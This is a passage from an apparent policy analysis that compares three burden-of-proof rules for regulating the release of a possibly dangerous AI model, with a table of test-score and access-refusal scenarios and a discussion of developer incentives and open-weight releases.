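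| What happens | The state must prove danger, and a refusal has no consequences | The state must prove danger, but a refusal allows a pause and an adverse inference | The developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports a score of 55 | The model may be released | The model may be released | The model stays off the market |
| The developer refuses access | The model may be released | A judge can pause the model for ten days, then assume at the hearing that it would have failed the test | The model stays off the market |
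| The developer gives access, and the model scores 65 | The state can stop it | The state can stop it | The model stays off the market |
| The developer gives access, and the model scores 55 again | The model may be released | The pause ends, and the model may be released | The model stays off the market |
| The developer gives access, and the model scores 38 | The model may be released | The model may be released | The model may be released |

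Under the rule in the left-hand column, a developer can only lose by giving access, because the regulator's test might produce the evidence that stops the model. Under the rule in the right-hand column, giving access helps only a developer that expects a score of 41 or less. A developer that expects 55 has little reason to cooperate, because its model will stay off the market either way. The middle rule gives the borderline developer the strongest reason to cooperate, since access will probably get the model onto the market and a refusal will probably keep it off. A developer that knows its model is dangerous can still gamble on the test, because a model with a true rate of 65 percent will score below 59 about 9 percent of the time.

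The middle rule still allows the release of a model that scores 55 after a full and honest test. The regulator can bring a second case against a closed model, but a second case isn't useful once the weights are public. A legislature could allow the closed release and move the burden of proof only for publishing the weights, requiring the developer to prove safety first.
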